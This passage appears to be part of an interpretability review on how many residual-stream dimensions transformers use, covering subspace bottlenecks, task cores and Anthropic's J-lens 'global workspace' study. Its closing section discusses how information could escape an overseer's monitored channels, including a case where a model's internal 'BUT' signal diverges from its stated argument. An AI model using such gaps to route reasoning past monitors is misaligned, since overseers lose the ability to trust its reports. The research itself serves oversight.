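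Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Suppose 100 of a stream's 1,000 directions have singular values of 10 and the other 900 have values of 1. Variance depends on the squared values, so the 100 strong directions hold 92% of it. The entropy-based effective rank uses the unsquared values and comes to about 565. The choice of text matters too. *Functional Subspace* used prompts for six word tasks, such as naming a country's capital, which probably vary less than ordinary text.

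The amount of variation also changes with depth. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used a related entropy measure and found that the activations of models trained to predict the next token become more compressed in the middle layers. Despite this compression, activations from intermediate layers usually gave better results than those from the final layer across 32 tasks such as classifying and clustering texts.

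### Why high variance does not imply influence

Outlier dimensions are units of the stream whose values are far larger than the rest, and a few of them can dominate any measure based on variance. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer. The participation ratio there therefore cannot exceed about 1.06, and the layer would appear almost one-dimensional. But they attribute that variance to massive activations, which occur at only a few token positions, so we can learn little from this direction about how ordinary tokens differ. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* excludes activations whose length is more than five standard deviations from the mean, which is one reason its figures are so much higher.

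As in the regressions for V1 and V2, the reader's weights matter as well as the variance. An outlier unit with a weight of 0.01 affects a linear reader no more than an ordinary unit with a weight of 1 and a ten-thousandth of the variance.

Some outliers do matter. In Wang's experiments, deleting the two largest outlier dimensions harmed ordinary prediction in both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large, but reduced copying only in the smaller model. Outliers can also act indirectly, by creating attention sinks or changing the length of the vector the model normalises. High variance is therefore poor evidence of whether a direction is influential.

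The largest fluctuations in V1 were similarly poor predictors of activity in V2. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) used reduced-rank regression on a language model's activations to predict brain activity in people listening to language, and found the same mismatch. Far fewer directions in the activations predicted brain activity than the model's dominant directions would suggest.

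### How much later layers need

A more direct test is to remove part of a layer's output and measure how much performance drops. The 96.9% figure for the residual stream in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* comes from such a test. It is best read as an upper limit, because the test restored directions in order of variance, and restoring the most influential ones first might have reached the same performance with fewer.

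*SliceGPT* (2024) makes the removal permanent in order to shrink a model. It runs sample texts through the model, applies PCA to the signal between blocks and keeps only the top directions. *IrekoGPT* (2026), which builds on this method, states the criterion as an equation. If Z holds a layer's activations, the method finds the d perpendicular directions, the columns of U, that minimise

‖Z − Z U Uᵀ‖².

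SliceGPT keeps the directions that best reconstruct the activations and deletes the rows and columns of the weight matrices that correspond to the rest. It would therefore discard a direction that contributes little to the activations, even if a later component depended on it. SliceGPT also fits different directions at each layer and adds a matrix to the residual connection to convert between them, so keeping d dimensions at every layer does not mean that the whole model uses the same d dimensions.

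What researchers call a bottleneck can also be quite wide. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, studied Mamba, a language model that carries a fixed-size state from token to token instead of using attention. They looked for subspaces whose activity varied strongly and whose removal lowered accuracy. Amplifying these subspaces improved performance on several benchmarks, so they matter. But the procedure selected 668 of the 768 candidates, or 87%, which is weak evidence that information passes through a small part of the layer.

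### Training layers to use a narrow channel

*Communication Subspaces Align with Training in ANNs* (Poggi, Mihalas and Mastrovito, 2024) measures the angles between the subspaces of activations and weights in ResNet-50, an image classifier, before and after training. Training aligned the activations more closely with the weights, although the effect was weaker in deeper layers. Pairs of weight layers also became more aligned throughout the network, whether they were joined directly, by a branch or by a connection that skips layers.

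Poggi and colleagues' comparison of networks before and after training cannot show that alignment is essential for deep networks to work properly, as they conclude. Alignment could be a by-product of learning. It also does not imply a narrow subspace, since two layers can match along every dimension. The result may not extend to all networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined several larger networks, including a transformer, and found only slight alignment between the strongest directions of neighbouring layers. This alignment appeared soon after training began and then became more diffuse.

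Other experiments force the channel to be narrow and measure what the model loses. Their practical purpose is to train one model across many computers linked by slow internet connections. Each computer holds a few layers and must send every token's activation to the next computer, so a narrower channel reduces the data sent.

#### Subspace Networks

In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) observed that the matrices that write to the stream become closer to low rank during ordinary training. They then required every attention layer and MLP to write within one shared subspace. In their main experiments, this subspace had 40 dimensions and the stream had 4,096.

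Let the columns of U be 40 perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this subspace. For a stream vector x and a token's embedding e, the sender transmits the 40 numbers

z = Uᵀ(x − e),

and the receiver recovers the full vector as

x = Uz + e.

The subtraction is necessary because the embeddings do not fit into the subspace. Suppose a stream has three dimensions and every component writes along (1, 1, 0). A token with embedding (5, −2, 7) might arrive as (8, 1, 7). Different tokens' embeddings point in different directions, so their stream vectors can span all three dimensions. Subtracting the embedding leaves (3, 3, 0), which one number can describe. The receiver can look up the embedding if it has the token's identity.

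Ramasinghe and colleagues tried confining the embeddings to the subspace as well, but this harmed performance. They therefore split each embedding into a trainable part inside the subspace and a fixed part, which can point in any direction and which every computer stores. The formulas above subtract and restore only the fixed part and the token's positional embedding. So the full stream can remain high-dimensional even though everything the layers add to it lies in 40 dimensions.

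The constraint did not appear to hurt the model's performance. Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a constrained 640-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens and measured its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where lower is better. Its perplexity was 12.53 on one collection of text and 12.67 on another, compared with 12.61 and 12.79 for an unconstrained model.

#### Later tests

Janson and colleagues obtained worse results from the same method, even with a wider channel of 256 dimensions. They compared it with their own method, which learns a separate subspace for each boundary between computers during training. The table gives the loss in nats for models split into eight parts, after training on equal amounts of text.

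| Parameters | Stream dimensions | Unconstrained | Subspace Networks | Learned subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 1,024 | 3.13 | 3.40 | 3.17 |
| 500 million | 1,536 | 2.84 | 3.12 | 2.84 |
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 2.68 | 3.08 | 2.73 |

In the largest model, the shared subspace added 0.40 nats to the loss, which divides the typical probability of the right next token by about 1.5. The learned subspaces added 0.05. They also differed from one boundary to another, with average angles of 53° to 72° between them, so a single subspace for the whole model would miss much of what matters at each boundary. However, the learned method restricts only seven boundaries, and layers on the same computer can still pass the full stream to each other.

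*ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) also found that Subspace Networks did worse than the design it proposes, although the researchers had to write their own version of Subspace Networks for the comparison. The ResBM design sends only 32 numbers per token between the blocks of a model with a 4,096-dimensional stream, and its perplexity was 21.77, nearly matching the 21.75 of an unconstrained model.

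This comparison favours the narrow model because Aboudib and colleagues trained it with the Muon optimiser and the unconstrained model with AdamW. In their tests, Muon made unconstrained models learn faster. Their compression also uses small nonlinear networks, so the 32 numbers need not correspond to any 32-dimensional subspace of an ordinary model's residual stream. Muon kept the rank of MLP output matrices higher than AdamW did, which suggests that the number of dimensions a layer uses depends partly on how developers train the model.

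These experiments are good evidence that transformers can learn to work with much narrower connections than they normally have, but not that ordinary transformers already use so few dimensions. Janson and colleagues found that the layers before each boundary adapt to its learned subspace, so the constraint causes some of the narrowness.

### Subspaces for a single task

The smallest figures come from studies of the dimensions a model needs for one task. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for directions that both vary and affect the output. The method applies singular value decomposition to HJᵀ, where H holds the activations and J holds the rate at which each task output changes with each unit. An outlier direction therefore scores low if it has little effect on the task outputs. Schiffman calls the resulting subspace an algorithmic core if keeping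 it alone preserves performance on the task and removing it reduces accuracy to about chance.

Three small transformers learned to predict a sequence built from four symbols, in which each symbol depended only on the one before it. Each transformer had a core of three dimensions out of 64, because four probabilities that add up to 1 have only three free values. The cores lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces, but their activity was almost perfectly correlated after a linear change of coordinates. Directions found in one model may therefore be useless in another that performs the same computation.

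The size of a core can also change while the task stays the same. Schiffman trained transformers to add numbers modulo 53 and kept training them long after they had mastered it. With weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed stable, but Schiffman had to remove more and more dimensions to reduce accuracy to chance. An overseer trying to block a behaviour could face the same problem, because removing one sufficient set of directions may leave another intact.

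In six language models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, one dimension controlled whether the model preferred a singular or a plural verb. Reversing it reversed the preference. This output is very simple, and when a single score responds nearly linearly, only one direction is involved. The indirect-object task takes several steps, and in the same models it required cores of several dimensions at two places.

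In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) searched for the smallest subspace that supports simple logical inference. The models had to judge whether a conclusion followed from two premises and answer with 1 or 2. Keeping only two of 4,096 dimensions at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B preserved most of this ability, as did keeping one of 3,840 at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. Removing the same dimensions reduced accuracy on this task to about chance but had little effect on other tasks. Some of those other tasks also used 1 and 2 as answers, so the subspace does more than choose between two labels.

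Kean and Boix-Adsera interpret the subspace as core machinery for logic. But earlier layers needed more dimensions, and a probe could classify arguments as valid or invalid almost perfectly at around the same depth. One or two dimensions may therefore hold a conclusion the model has already computed, while the reasoning behind it takes up more dimensions.

A wider set of tasks needs more dimensions. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, and asked it to complete another example. They did this for 34 relations. At layer 30, close to the output, they found the directions in which activations varied together with the right answers, and kept enough of them to account for 98% of the total squared strength of this covariation. This took 68 to 73 of the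 4,096 dimensions.

Accuracy was 66.0% with consistent examples and 40.0% when Tang and colleagues corrupted them, for instance by shuffling the answers. They then patched activations from the consistent prompts into the corrupted ones.

- Patching the whole activation raised accuracy to 65.5%.
- Patching the 73-dimensional subspace raised it to 60.5%, which recovers 78.8% of the gap.
- Patching the other 4,023 dimensions left it at 40.0%.

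In a separate test, Tang and colleagues tried to switch the model from one relation to another. Patching their subspace worked 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for one taken from unrelated relations, so the number of patched dimensions cannot explain the effect. They do not claim that the whole computation is this narrow. They also estimated the subspace late in the model, where much of the work of identifying the relation may already be complete.

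### From one task to a whole model

Huang and Hahn's method divides the whole stream into subspaces without being given a task. It rotates the activations, splits the coordinates into groups and adjusts the rotation so that, within every group, each activation lies close to another. The idea is that a subspace holding one set of mutually exclusive features contains tight clusters, while a subspace that mixes two sets contains many more combinations. If two subspaces still share too much information, the method merges them. In their toy network, the method recovered the two groups of features.

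They tested the division on known circuits in GPT-2 small by changing one piece of information, such as the previous token, and patching each subspace in turn. They scored how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces, from 0 for an even spread to near 1 for strong concentration. The score averaged 0.71 over five tests, both with and without adjustments for subspace size or variance. Two divisions based on principal components scored 0.38 and 0.32, and a random one scored 0.21. A layer can therefore use its full width while keeping different kinds of information largely in different subspaces.

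The logic experiments also suggest that a layer passes on more dimensions than logic alone needs. When Kean and Boix-Adsera kept only the logic subspace, the models did much worse at arithmetic, factual questions and predicting ordinary text, so these abilities depended on other dimensions. If every family of tasks needed 70 dimensions of its own, 59 families would fill Llama-3-8B's residual stream.

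The subspace that many single tasks need at a particular layer can fairly be called narrow, at least late in the model. Attention outputs are narrow only in a loose sense, since their effective rank is around 60% of the available dimensions and recovering nearly all of their effect takes 39% of them. There is little evidence that the full residual stream of an ordinarily trained transformer is narrow, and the directions that matter change from layer to layer.

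## A small set of directions that many components read

A residual stream that uses nearly all its width could still hold only a few items of a certain kind at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, makes a claim of this sort. They looked for directions that make a model more likely to say particular words, and found that many later components read these directions even when the model never says the words. The title refers to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes available to many specialised brain processes by entering a small shared channel. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025.

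### From a middle layer to the vocabulary

The method, called the J-lens, measures how a small change in a middle layer affects the model's later output. A slight change in one unit of the stream vector h at layer ℓ and token position t alters the final-layer vectors at position t and at every later position. The rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian, whose entry in row i, column j is the rate at which final unit i changes with middle-layer unit j.

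These rates depend on the text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average them over the starting positions t, over the later positions t′ (including t itself) and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

This gives one square matrix per layer. For Sonnet 4.5, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.

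They then multiply J(ℓ) by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which produces the token scores. The product W_U J(ℓ) has one row per token. Each row is a direction in the stream at layer ℓ, called a J-lens vector, and moving along it raises that token's score more, on average, than moving the same distance in any other direction. To read an activation h, the researchers calculate

softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h)),

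where norm is the model's usual normalisation, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the row of W_U for "spider" is (1, 0). The J-lens vector for "spider" is then the first row of the Jacobian, averaged over contexts. If that row is (0.5, 1) in half of all contexts and (0.5, −1) in the other half, the average is (0.5, 0). The second dimension has twice the effect of the first in every context, but its sign changes, so it cancels out. This is partly intentional, since the researchers are looking for a general tendency to say a word, separate from how the model uses the concept in one context. But it also means the lens can miss a direction that has a strong influence in every context.

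Schiffman's search for algorithmic cores also used rates of change, but only for the outputs of one task, and it gave more weight to directions in which activations vary widely. The J-lens covers the whole vocabulary and does not account for how much the activations vary.

Two older methods also turn activations into lists of tokens. The logit lens applies W_U directly to a middle layer, as if the later layers changed nothing. It works well near the output and poorly in earlier layers. The tuned lens fits a regression at each layer to match the model's final predictions. On one prompt, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of Mars in order to answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, whereas the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. (Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, whatever the model's actual depth.)

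Nanda (2026), who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the difference in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. A regression picks up whatever the later layers usually compute, but a Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that computation. In two-hop questions, which require an unspoken intermediate step, ablating the J-lens directions changed the model's output about twice as much as ablating the directions from either older method.

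### Why the J-space is not a subspace

In the middle layers, the J-lens vectors span most of the stream, so almost any activation is some combination of them. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space more strictly, as the set of activations that are positively weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25.

Suppose a stream has three dimensions, the J-lens vectors lie along its three axes, and the limit is one vector at a time. The J-space then consists of three rays. It contains (2, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), but not their sum, (2, 3, 0), or (−2, 0, 0). A linear subspace containing the first two would contain all four. With a higher limit, each choice of vectors gives a cone instead of a ray, and the J-space is the union of these cones.

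The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder is the activation minus that point. The researchers approximate that point by adding one J-lens vector at a time. Many J-lens vectors overlap, so a different selection of them may fit almost as well.

This definition means that the J-space has no null space. The remainder is what cannot be built from a few J-lens vectors, and other components may well read it. The J-space also has no dedicated units. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that the same units carry J-space content and everything else, whereas their version of global workspace theory predicts dedicated neurons with long-range connections. In this respect the J-space is more like the channel from V1 to V2, whose weights were spread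 broadly across the V1 neurons.

### How much the J-space holds

To count the active J-lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues added them to the reconstruction of an activation until the next one improved it less than a random direction would. The median count was close to zero in the first third of the model and about 25 in the middle layers. These vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained. The J-space is therefore narrow in the number of directions active at once and in the variance they carry.

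A set of 25 J-lens vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far ranked among the top 25 J-lens tokens in at least one middle layer, and one or two did in a single layer. When the list contained only animals, nearly all of its 80 words ranked in the top 25 in at least one of these layers once the model had read the first few, including many it had not yet read. The researchers conclude that the model represented the category using the directions of many related words. When the list switched to another category, the old words disappeared within a few tokens.

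Dehaene and colleagues suspected that the figure of 25 was too high, because several tokens may describe one object or scene. They compared it with the three or four items that human working memory usually holds, and suggested that the J-space may contain something closer to a single state of mind than to dozens of separate contents.

The limit also seems to depend on the task. When Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence while thinking about two concepts, both concepts often appeared at the same token, at about the rate expected by chance. But when the two items were a concept and the answer to an arithmetic problem, one appeared at only 9% of the tokens where the other was present, compared with 29% expected by chance. The second task also reduced the share of trials in which the arithmetic answer appeared anywhere in the response from 95% to 72%.

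The 10% figure depends partly on the vocabulary. A concept that takes several tokens to write has no J-lens vector, so "blackmail" shows up only as "black". One of two workarounds Gurnee and colleagues tried, the template lens, averages the activations just before a given word across many passages, then adjusts for how activations normally vary. It covered about 12,700 words and identified long words about as well as short ones, although like the tuned lens it sometimes showed the answer too early.

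The oracle lens trains a model to propose phrases whose directions together reconstruct an activation. In Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance after activations were rescaled to vary equally in all directions. The rescaling means this figure is not directly comparable with the 10%. Many of the phrases also just predicted upcoming text. The result still suggests that single tokens don't capture some of what a model could put into words.

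A list of tokens also doesn't show how the concepts are related. For example, a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model has linked the number to the animal. The researchers also can't make sense of some readouts.

### Which components read it

In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts have the properties of a workspace only between about layer 38 and layer 92. Before this band they are mostly noise, and after it they mostly show the next token. Several measurements change near layer 38. For example, the top token begins to persist from one position to the next, and the J-lens vectors spread from a small subspace to most of the residual stream.

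These measurements all rely on the J-lens, so the early noise could come from the method, which at those depths uses one averaged matrix to approximate many later layers. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also ran a test without the lens. They blended the embeddings of two country names and put the blend after phrases such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The processing does seem to change at this depth, but the test cannot rule out that earlier layers hold something the model could put into words.

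#### The next layer

To test whether components read J-lens vectors more strongly than other directions, the researchers fed each vector on its own into the next MLP and divided the length of the output by the typical output length for a random direction. The ratio was about 1 before the band, rose to roughly 10 within it and fell again near the output. It stayed near 1 throughout for the directions that the previous layer's neurons write along. A real activation contains many other signals that affect how an MLP responds, so the tenfold figure is only a rough guide to what happens on ordinary text.

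The MLP neurons' weights support the same conclusion. The researchers compared each neuron with equal numbers of J-lens vectors and neuron directions from neighbouring layers. The closest match was a J-lens vector for about 15% of neurons before the band and 60% to 65% within it, compared with 50% expected by chance. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that in some parts of the network, J-space patterns have about a hundred times as many components reading from and writing to them as ordinary patterns do. That figure is a count of connections, not a measure of how strongly an MLP amplifies the patterns.

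Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-lens only approximates the model's own format, so its vectors may not be exactly the directions that these components use. They base this on a test of directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Early in the band, the next MLP amplified the dictionary directions most closely aligned with the J-space even more than it amplified the J-lens vectors.

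#### Other token positions

To find out how J-space content reaches other token positions, the researchers selected the top 1% of attention heads in the band, ranked by how strongly each head's W_OV map passes on J-lens vectors and how recognisable it keeps each one. They then ablated these heads and, for comparison, equal numbers of random heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Selected heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
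|---|---|---|
| Top 25 J-lens tokens still in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the predicted next token changed | 5% | 2% |

Another experiment added a J-lens vector to the activations on the user's message and asked the model what thought it could detect. Ablating the selected heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while ablating random heads did not reduce it. The selected heads therefore relay J-space content, though most ordinary predictions barely depend on them.

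J-lens vectors match the heads' value and output maps better than their query and key maps, so they are better suited to showing what heads copy than where heads attend. Signals like those that Franco and colleagues traced through queries and keys in smaller models might be harder to see with the J-lens.

### Splitting a concept in two

If later components use the J-space, changing its contents should change the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping two concepts: they measured how much of each concept's J-lens vector an activation contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged. For example, 3 × spider + 1 × ant + rest would become 1 × spider + 3 × ant + rest. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 before the swap and 6 after it, although neither animal's name appears in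 the prompt or the answer.

Other directions that encode the same concept might work just as well. To test this, the researchers recorded the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, made up of a combination of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and tried to change which item it named by swapping only one of the two parts.

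For two-hop reasoning, the concept vector came from prompts that implied the same unspoken concept in different ways. This time the J-space part combined 25 J-lens vectors and typically held 10% to 15% of the variance. The table shows how often each swap put the new item among the model's top five outputs, and how often it put the matching answer first on 90 two-hop questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-hop reasoning |
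|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the words themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with re-entry blocked | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, the researchers tested whether later layers read the concept from the remainder and then write it into the J-space. They blocked this by holding the relevant J-lens amounts, at every position and layer, at their values from the unmodified run. Most of the remainder's effect disappeared.

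The 28% shows that later components can read a concept from the remainder, and in these questions most of its influence then passes through the J-space. An overseer should therefore not assume that everything outside the J-space has no effect.

The result for naming an item is less surprising, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on words. The regressions for V1 and V2 similarly favoured the dimensions they had selected for prediction. The researchers also rescaled the two parts to the same length, although the J-space part is normally only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The comparison therefore shows which part has more influence for its length, not how much each contributes in normal operation.

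The reasoning result is harder to explain as an artifact of the method. The J-lens vector for "spider" comes from its effect on the word "spider", yet swapping it changes a numerical answer. The vector for a concept could still overlap with the vector for its answer, as the vectors for "France" and "Paris" might. If so, swapping the answers directly would work at the same depth as swapping the intermediate concepts. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

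#### One direction, several uses

The claim that many components read the same direction needs a different test. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap from France to China in questions about the capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled.

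Swaps worked best when the original concept was already strongly present in the J-lens readout. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between numbers never worked at normal strength, so the evidence for a shared direction is good for countries and poor for small numbers. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or represent them along directions that do not match the J-lens vectors for the number words.

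### Removing the J-space in fourteen tasks

Gurnee and colleagues also removed J-space contents in bulk by ablating the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position across a range of layers. They varied the strength of the ablation by widening or narrowing that range. They spared tokens that the intact model was likely to output next, so that the ablation would affect internal reasoning more than output. The ablation disturbed most predictions on ordinary text much less than it disturbed two-hop reasoning.

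They then scored Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks, with the intact Haiku 4.5 as a reference.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost no loss, even under the heaviest ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, picking the odd one out, finding answers in a passage, classifying sentiment, judging grammar |
| Scores well below those of the intact Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia, two-hop reasoning, translation, writing sonnets |
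| Smaller loss when the model wrote out its reasoning | School maths problems, with and without written steps |

Accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero under the heaviest ablation. The maths results fit the idea that the J-space holds intermediate steps, since a model that writes its steps down can rely less on storing them internally.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the pattern as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing, but the form of the answer may also matter. Most of the tasks that the model could still do after the ablation ask for a choice, a label or words from a passage, while most of those it did worse on require it to compose an answer. Trivia also fits the division poorly, because it often takes a single step of recall, which the paper elsewhere counts as automatic, yet the ablation harmed it badly. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot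 predict which tasks will need the J-space, and other experiments found tasks that do not use it even when it contains the relevant information.

### Replications and objections

Nanda is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a shared space and that the J-lens gives partial access to it, but is less convinced by the detailed claims about the space's structure. The reason to expect a shared space is that models recall facts before it is clear whether they will be needed. On reading "Michael Jordan", a model looks up "basketball" whether or not the text goes on to mention his sport. Many later computations might use that fact, so it helps to store it along a consistent direction that they can all read. Some of those computations end with the model outputting "basketball", which would explain why a method based on outputs can find the direction.

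By the same argument, information that only one component writes and only one reads doesn't need a shared direction. The channel from the inhibition heads to head 9.9 in GPT-2 small might be an example, since it carries a name's position in the text rather than a word. A map of the J-space could miss such private channels even if it captured the shared ones perfectly.

Nanda also considers averaged Jacobians a crude way to find directions. They will miss some concepts and suggest others that are not there. These errors matter more for interventions than for reading, because an imprecise vector removes only part of a concept and disturbs other things. Nanda expects the lens to be most useful in alignment audits, for suggesting hypotheses that other methods would then have to check.

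#### Qwen and other open models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with mixed results. They averaged their J-lens over only 25 passages, but this is probably not a serious problem, because Gurnee and colleagues found that even ten passages gave good results.

- Readouts and swaps both worked for concepts that the model represents in one language and expresses in another.
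- Swaps changed the model's reports of what it was thinking about, but only weakly.
- Asking the model to think about something changed the readout with moderate success.
- In two-hop questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.
- The poetry and arithmetic tests failed.

Nanda considers the core claims replicated, and suggests that the failures may have come from experimental errors or a less capable model. The two-hop questions may also have been too easy, because they used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. The replication is good evidence that J-lens readouts are informative in models other than Claude, but it doesn't yet confirm the strongest result from Sonnet 4.5, that intermediate concepts in the J-space drive multi-step reasoning.

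What the J-lens can detect also depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean", and these appeared in the J-lens readout after ambiguous sentences, crossword clues and lines of poetry. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise puns and other wordplay, although ablating them had little effect. A model without such tokens might represent the same idea, but the J-lens would have no vector for it.

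In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated J-lens vectors for 23 open-weight language models. They compared how pairs of models from different families arrange the same 1,456 words, using a score that is about 0 for unrelated arrangements and 1 for matching ones. The average score rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. The unembedding vectors alone scored 0.64, so much of the agreement was already present in the output vocabulary.

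A rotation fitted on some words also mapped the vectors for other words from one model to another, keeping 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. Schiffman's results had suggested that directions found in one model may be useless in another, and such a rotation offers a way to translate them. But Murphy and Brostow did not test whether many components in these models read the J-lens vectors, so the similar geometry is not evidence that each model has a workspace.

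#### Is reportability built in?

Hoel, a consciousness researcher, argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (2026) that the J-lens is essentially an averaged measure of how much an internal state can influence the output. On this view, the J-space's reportability is unsurprising, and reasoning and flexible use may simply come with it. Hoel notes that even the simpler logit lens finds much of the same structure.

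The first part of this objection is right about verbal reports, because the method selects directions for their effect on words. The two-hop experiments partly answer it. Later layers used the direction that promotes "spider" to work out the number of legs, which the selection method did not guarantee, and the rest of the concept vector was much less effective. Hoel accepts that reportable information may be useful for multi-step reasoning, and objects mainly to treating the results as progress towards showing that a model is conscious. Anthropic says the results do not show whether Claude has experiences. That debate does not affect whether the J-space works as a communication channel.

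Hoel also questions which band of layers counts as the workspace. J-lens readouts are most reportable near the output, yet Gurnee and colleagues exclude those layers because the readouts there mostly show the next token. They had already described this late boundary as "somewhat post-hoc" and acknowledged that they had no principled definition for it.

In Sonnet 4.5, a comparison of J-lens vectors between layers shows three fairly distinct blocks. Hoel cites an outside analysis of several open models, based on Anthropic's code, that shows no such sharp division. That analysis was not an exact replication, but other evidence supports it. Nanda found four or five overlapping bands in Qwen, and Gurnee and colleagues reported more gradual transitions in some models and said that their sampling of layers exaggerated the sharpness. On present evidence, then, language models do not generally have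 a clean three-part structure. The swap experiments do not depend on one, but anyone monitoring the J-space would have to work out for each model which layers to read.

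## Whether safety-relevant information can lie outside the measured channels

An overseer who monitors the J-space, or any other set of directions, could miss information that influences the model's output. Some later component has to read that information, so it must lie in some channel, but the overseer may not have measured that channel.

The first claim follows from the definition of a read direction. If changing one part of an activation changes the output, at least one later component (possibly the unembedding) must respond differently, because otherwise the output would stay the same. That component therefore reads the changed direction.

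This argument gives an overseer little practical help. It does not identify the component, and the directions that at least one component reads probably span nearly the whole residual stream, because an MLP's neurons can together read every direction in it. Testing directions one at a time can also miss an influence. If a model refuses a request when either of two flags is present, and both are present, it will still refuse after one is erased.

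A measured set of channels could miss information for several reasons. Perhaps no component reads the information, or only a few do, through a private channel. The information may act through a route that the measurement leaves out, such as normalisation or a later token. Its channel may also be active only in rare contexts.

### Information that no component reads

In the earlier three-unit example, a probe could decode the warning flag perfectly even though the receiver didn't use it. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers using probes between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. The networks may not have used some of that information either.

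Unread information cannot cause harm by itself, but an overseer might still want to see it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a possible example. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, then started its answer for it with the option it had not preferred. The token "BUT" immediately became prominent in the J-lens readout, yet the model argued for the imposed option 88% of the time. It did so only 3% of the time when the imposed answer was factually wrong or absurd for the person described.

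Someone reading only the outputs would rarely have noticed any conflict. The experiment did not test whether later components read the "BUT" signal, so the signal may have had unmeasured effects.

Showing that nothing reads a direction is hard because any test covers only certain tasks. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was given sentences that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" from the early workspace layers barely affected how well the model could name the country. But when the model had to name a different country, the same removal made it about five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake. A researcher who had tried only the first task would have concluded that nothing important read this direction at those layers.

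### Computation that bypasses the J-space

A map of the J-space could miss private channels such as the one between GPT-2 small's inhibition heads and head 9.9. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger computations in Sonnet 4.5 can also proceed without the J-space.

In one experiment, the model read passages whose language was obvious but never named. After a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the J-lens amounts for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still noticed when the passage contained a French sentence.

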